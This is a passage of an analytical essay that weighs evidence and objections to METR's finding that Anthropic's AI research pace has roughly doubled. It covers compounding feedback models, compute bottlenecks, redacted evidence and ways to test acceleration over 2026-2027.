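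The curve has the same weakness as the population formula of 1960 and rests on far less data. It extrapolates from one change of pace at one company, whereas von Foerster and his colleagues had two thousand years of estimates. Cotra's mechanism is better than theirs, because a company can use improved software in its own research within months, but the mechanism still has to be strong enough to sustain the faster pace. If software improves 2.5 times as fast for another year, it gets a further 2.25 doublings ahead of the old trend. To hold that pace without extra compute for experiments, the speed-up of researchers would have to grow by a further factor of 2.8 if β is a third, or 23 if β is 1.

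METR's pilot gives a rough idea of whether that is feasible. If Anthropic managed two upgrades a year as useful as the one from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, researchers would become 3.2 times as fast each year. At that rate, the acceleration would continue in the first case but soon fade in the second.

O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, objects that engineers who write code several times faster must still wait for computing time, power and clean data. Cotra's formula accounts for part of this, since it gives experiments and labour equal weight, but it assumes that labour can replace experiments fairly easily. If the two are stronger complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, faster researchers alone can at most double the pace of software progress. A two- to threefold speed-up in software would then be at or above that limit, so either Anthropic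 must also have expanded its experiments, or labour must be able to replace experiments more easily than that elasticity implies.

### One jump or a steeper line

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out another reading, that the company made one large advance and will return to its old pace. He concedes that the public models alone are consistent with this reading, since they show a step up at the model called Mythos and no other change in slope. But the unreleased models continue to rise steeply after Mythos, and including the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

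This is a good reply if those models' scores are reliable, but outsiders can't test models they can't use. The apparent speed-up also depends on which models are used for comparison. Benjamin Todd noted that Mythos looked like about six months of progress in 2.2 months on Anthropic's index, while some people considered it on trend on Epoch AI's index. A commenter on his blog explained that both charts use Anthropic's scores, but the second also includes models from OpenAI and Google. The same choice accounts for the difference between METR's 1.9 and its 1.4.

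A year is also short compared with the jumps in other fields. After the Fairey Delta 2's record flight, the airspeed record rose faster than ever for nine years. An observer in 1957 could not have told from the chart whether the jump or the new pace would last. Neither the old pace nor the new one continued.

Forecasters who expected little acceleration may also have been wrong. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. That could still prove right if the true figure is at the low end of METR's range. Anyone who now expects the pace to fall back needs a reason why AI's help would stop increasing, and METR found none in the data it saw.

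### Automated tasks and faster progress

In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how far AI had automated its research tasks. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied that people were drawing unjustified conclusions from it. He argued that delegating a task to AI is not the same as automating it, that automating tasks doesn't automate the whole process, and that an automated process doesn't guarantee faster progress, let alone an intelligence explosion.

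He gives software engineering as a precedent. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers. They release software somewhat faster, though the benefit to users remains unclear. He expects the same when AI takes over research tasks. People can hand over whatever they understand well enough to specify, but they still have to do the work between the tasks, which is essential and hard to formalise. On Anthropic's chart, the highest level of automation still stood at 0 percent.

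METR's assessment, published about six weeks later, answers part of Narayanan's criticism. He objected to inferring faster progress from the automation of tasks, whereas METR measured how quickly the models themselves improved. If Anthropic's models really gain two years' worth of ability in one year, something has sped up progress as well as activity.

Narayanan's other argument is harder to answer. He describes a "production-progress paradox", in which individual scientists become more productive while science as a whole slows down. Organisations end up pursuing output because they can see it as it happens, whereas progress becomes clear only in retrospect. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and their ideas converge. A benchmark index offers limited protection, since a company can improve at what its tests measure without improving as much at research. Narayanan thinks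 it is too early to tell whether this will hurt companies that rely on AI for research.

The human bottleneck Narayanan predicts would limit the loop but not necessarily keep it slow. In the strictest model, the speed-up can reach tenfold if people still do a tenth of the work and a hundredfold if they do a hundredth, so the limit depends on whether the human share keeps shrinking. Narayanan thinks it shouldn't shrink to nothing, because people need points of contact with the process to stay in control. In his July keynote at a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan 2026), he said people should take recursive self-improvement seriously, but that no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

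IFP, an American think tank, takes a position between the two camps. It finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but thinks it is much less clear how much such automation would accelerate AI capabilities.

### The withheld evidence

Brinsa complains that the public received METR's verdict without the evidence for it. The complaint is fair, since the finding could affect both law and financial markets. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on how much of the acceleration is due to AI and on the absence of bottlenecks, the two points that matter most for whether the loop can sustain itself.

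Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. He may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Publishing more of it might therefore widen the disagreement instead of ending it.

METR's terms give some protection against selective publication. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic also has incentives both to overstate and to understate its speed-up. A company about to sell shares benefits from appearing to progress quickly, but crossing its own safety threshold invites stricter scrutiny. In August, Anthropic's public wording made the acceleration sound smaller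 than the private estimate. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company, which would let outsiders check the full evidence without giving it to competitors.

### What the next year could show

The three main readings predict different amounts of progress. The table again measures this in years of progress at the old pace, and it starts in October 2026 with the pace already doubled. The compounding row uses the same curve as the calculation above.

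| Pattern | October 2026 to April 2027 | April to October 2027 | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single jump, then the old pace | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Steady faster pace | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Compounding | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.4 |

After six months, a steady pace and a compounding one would still look almost the same. Even a full year may not separate them. If next year's estimate is as imprecise as this year's, the interval would run from about 1.6 to 2.9 for a true pace of 2, and from about 2.7 to 5 for a true pace of 3.4. Progress in the second half of the year is more informative than the year's total. Under compounding, the second half should bring nearly twice as much progress as the first, while a fading feedback loop would bring less.

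If the measured speed-up for all developers stays near 1.4 while the Anthropic figure stays near 2, the difference is more likely to reflect Anthropic catching up or a peculiarity of its scores. If both figures rise, the case for a general acceleration is much stronger.

Revenue is public but a less reliable guide. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This growth rate could rise without either OpenAI or Anthropic speeding up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate moved towards tenfold as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. Combined revenue will be a better test of acceleration once Anthropic makes up most of it and this effect runs out.

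None of these curves alone would show that AI was the cause. To test that, METR could repeat its randomised test with each new model and on research tasks that lack a simple score, and Anthropic could publish how its compute for experiments has grown. If researchers keep getting faster while that compute grows as it did before, and the models still improve at an increasing rate, AI is driving the acceleration. If progress rises and falls with the compute available for experiments, Tadepalli is right about the cause, and how long the acceleration lasts will depend on the supply of compute.
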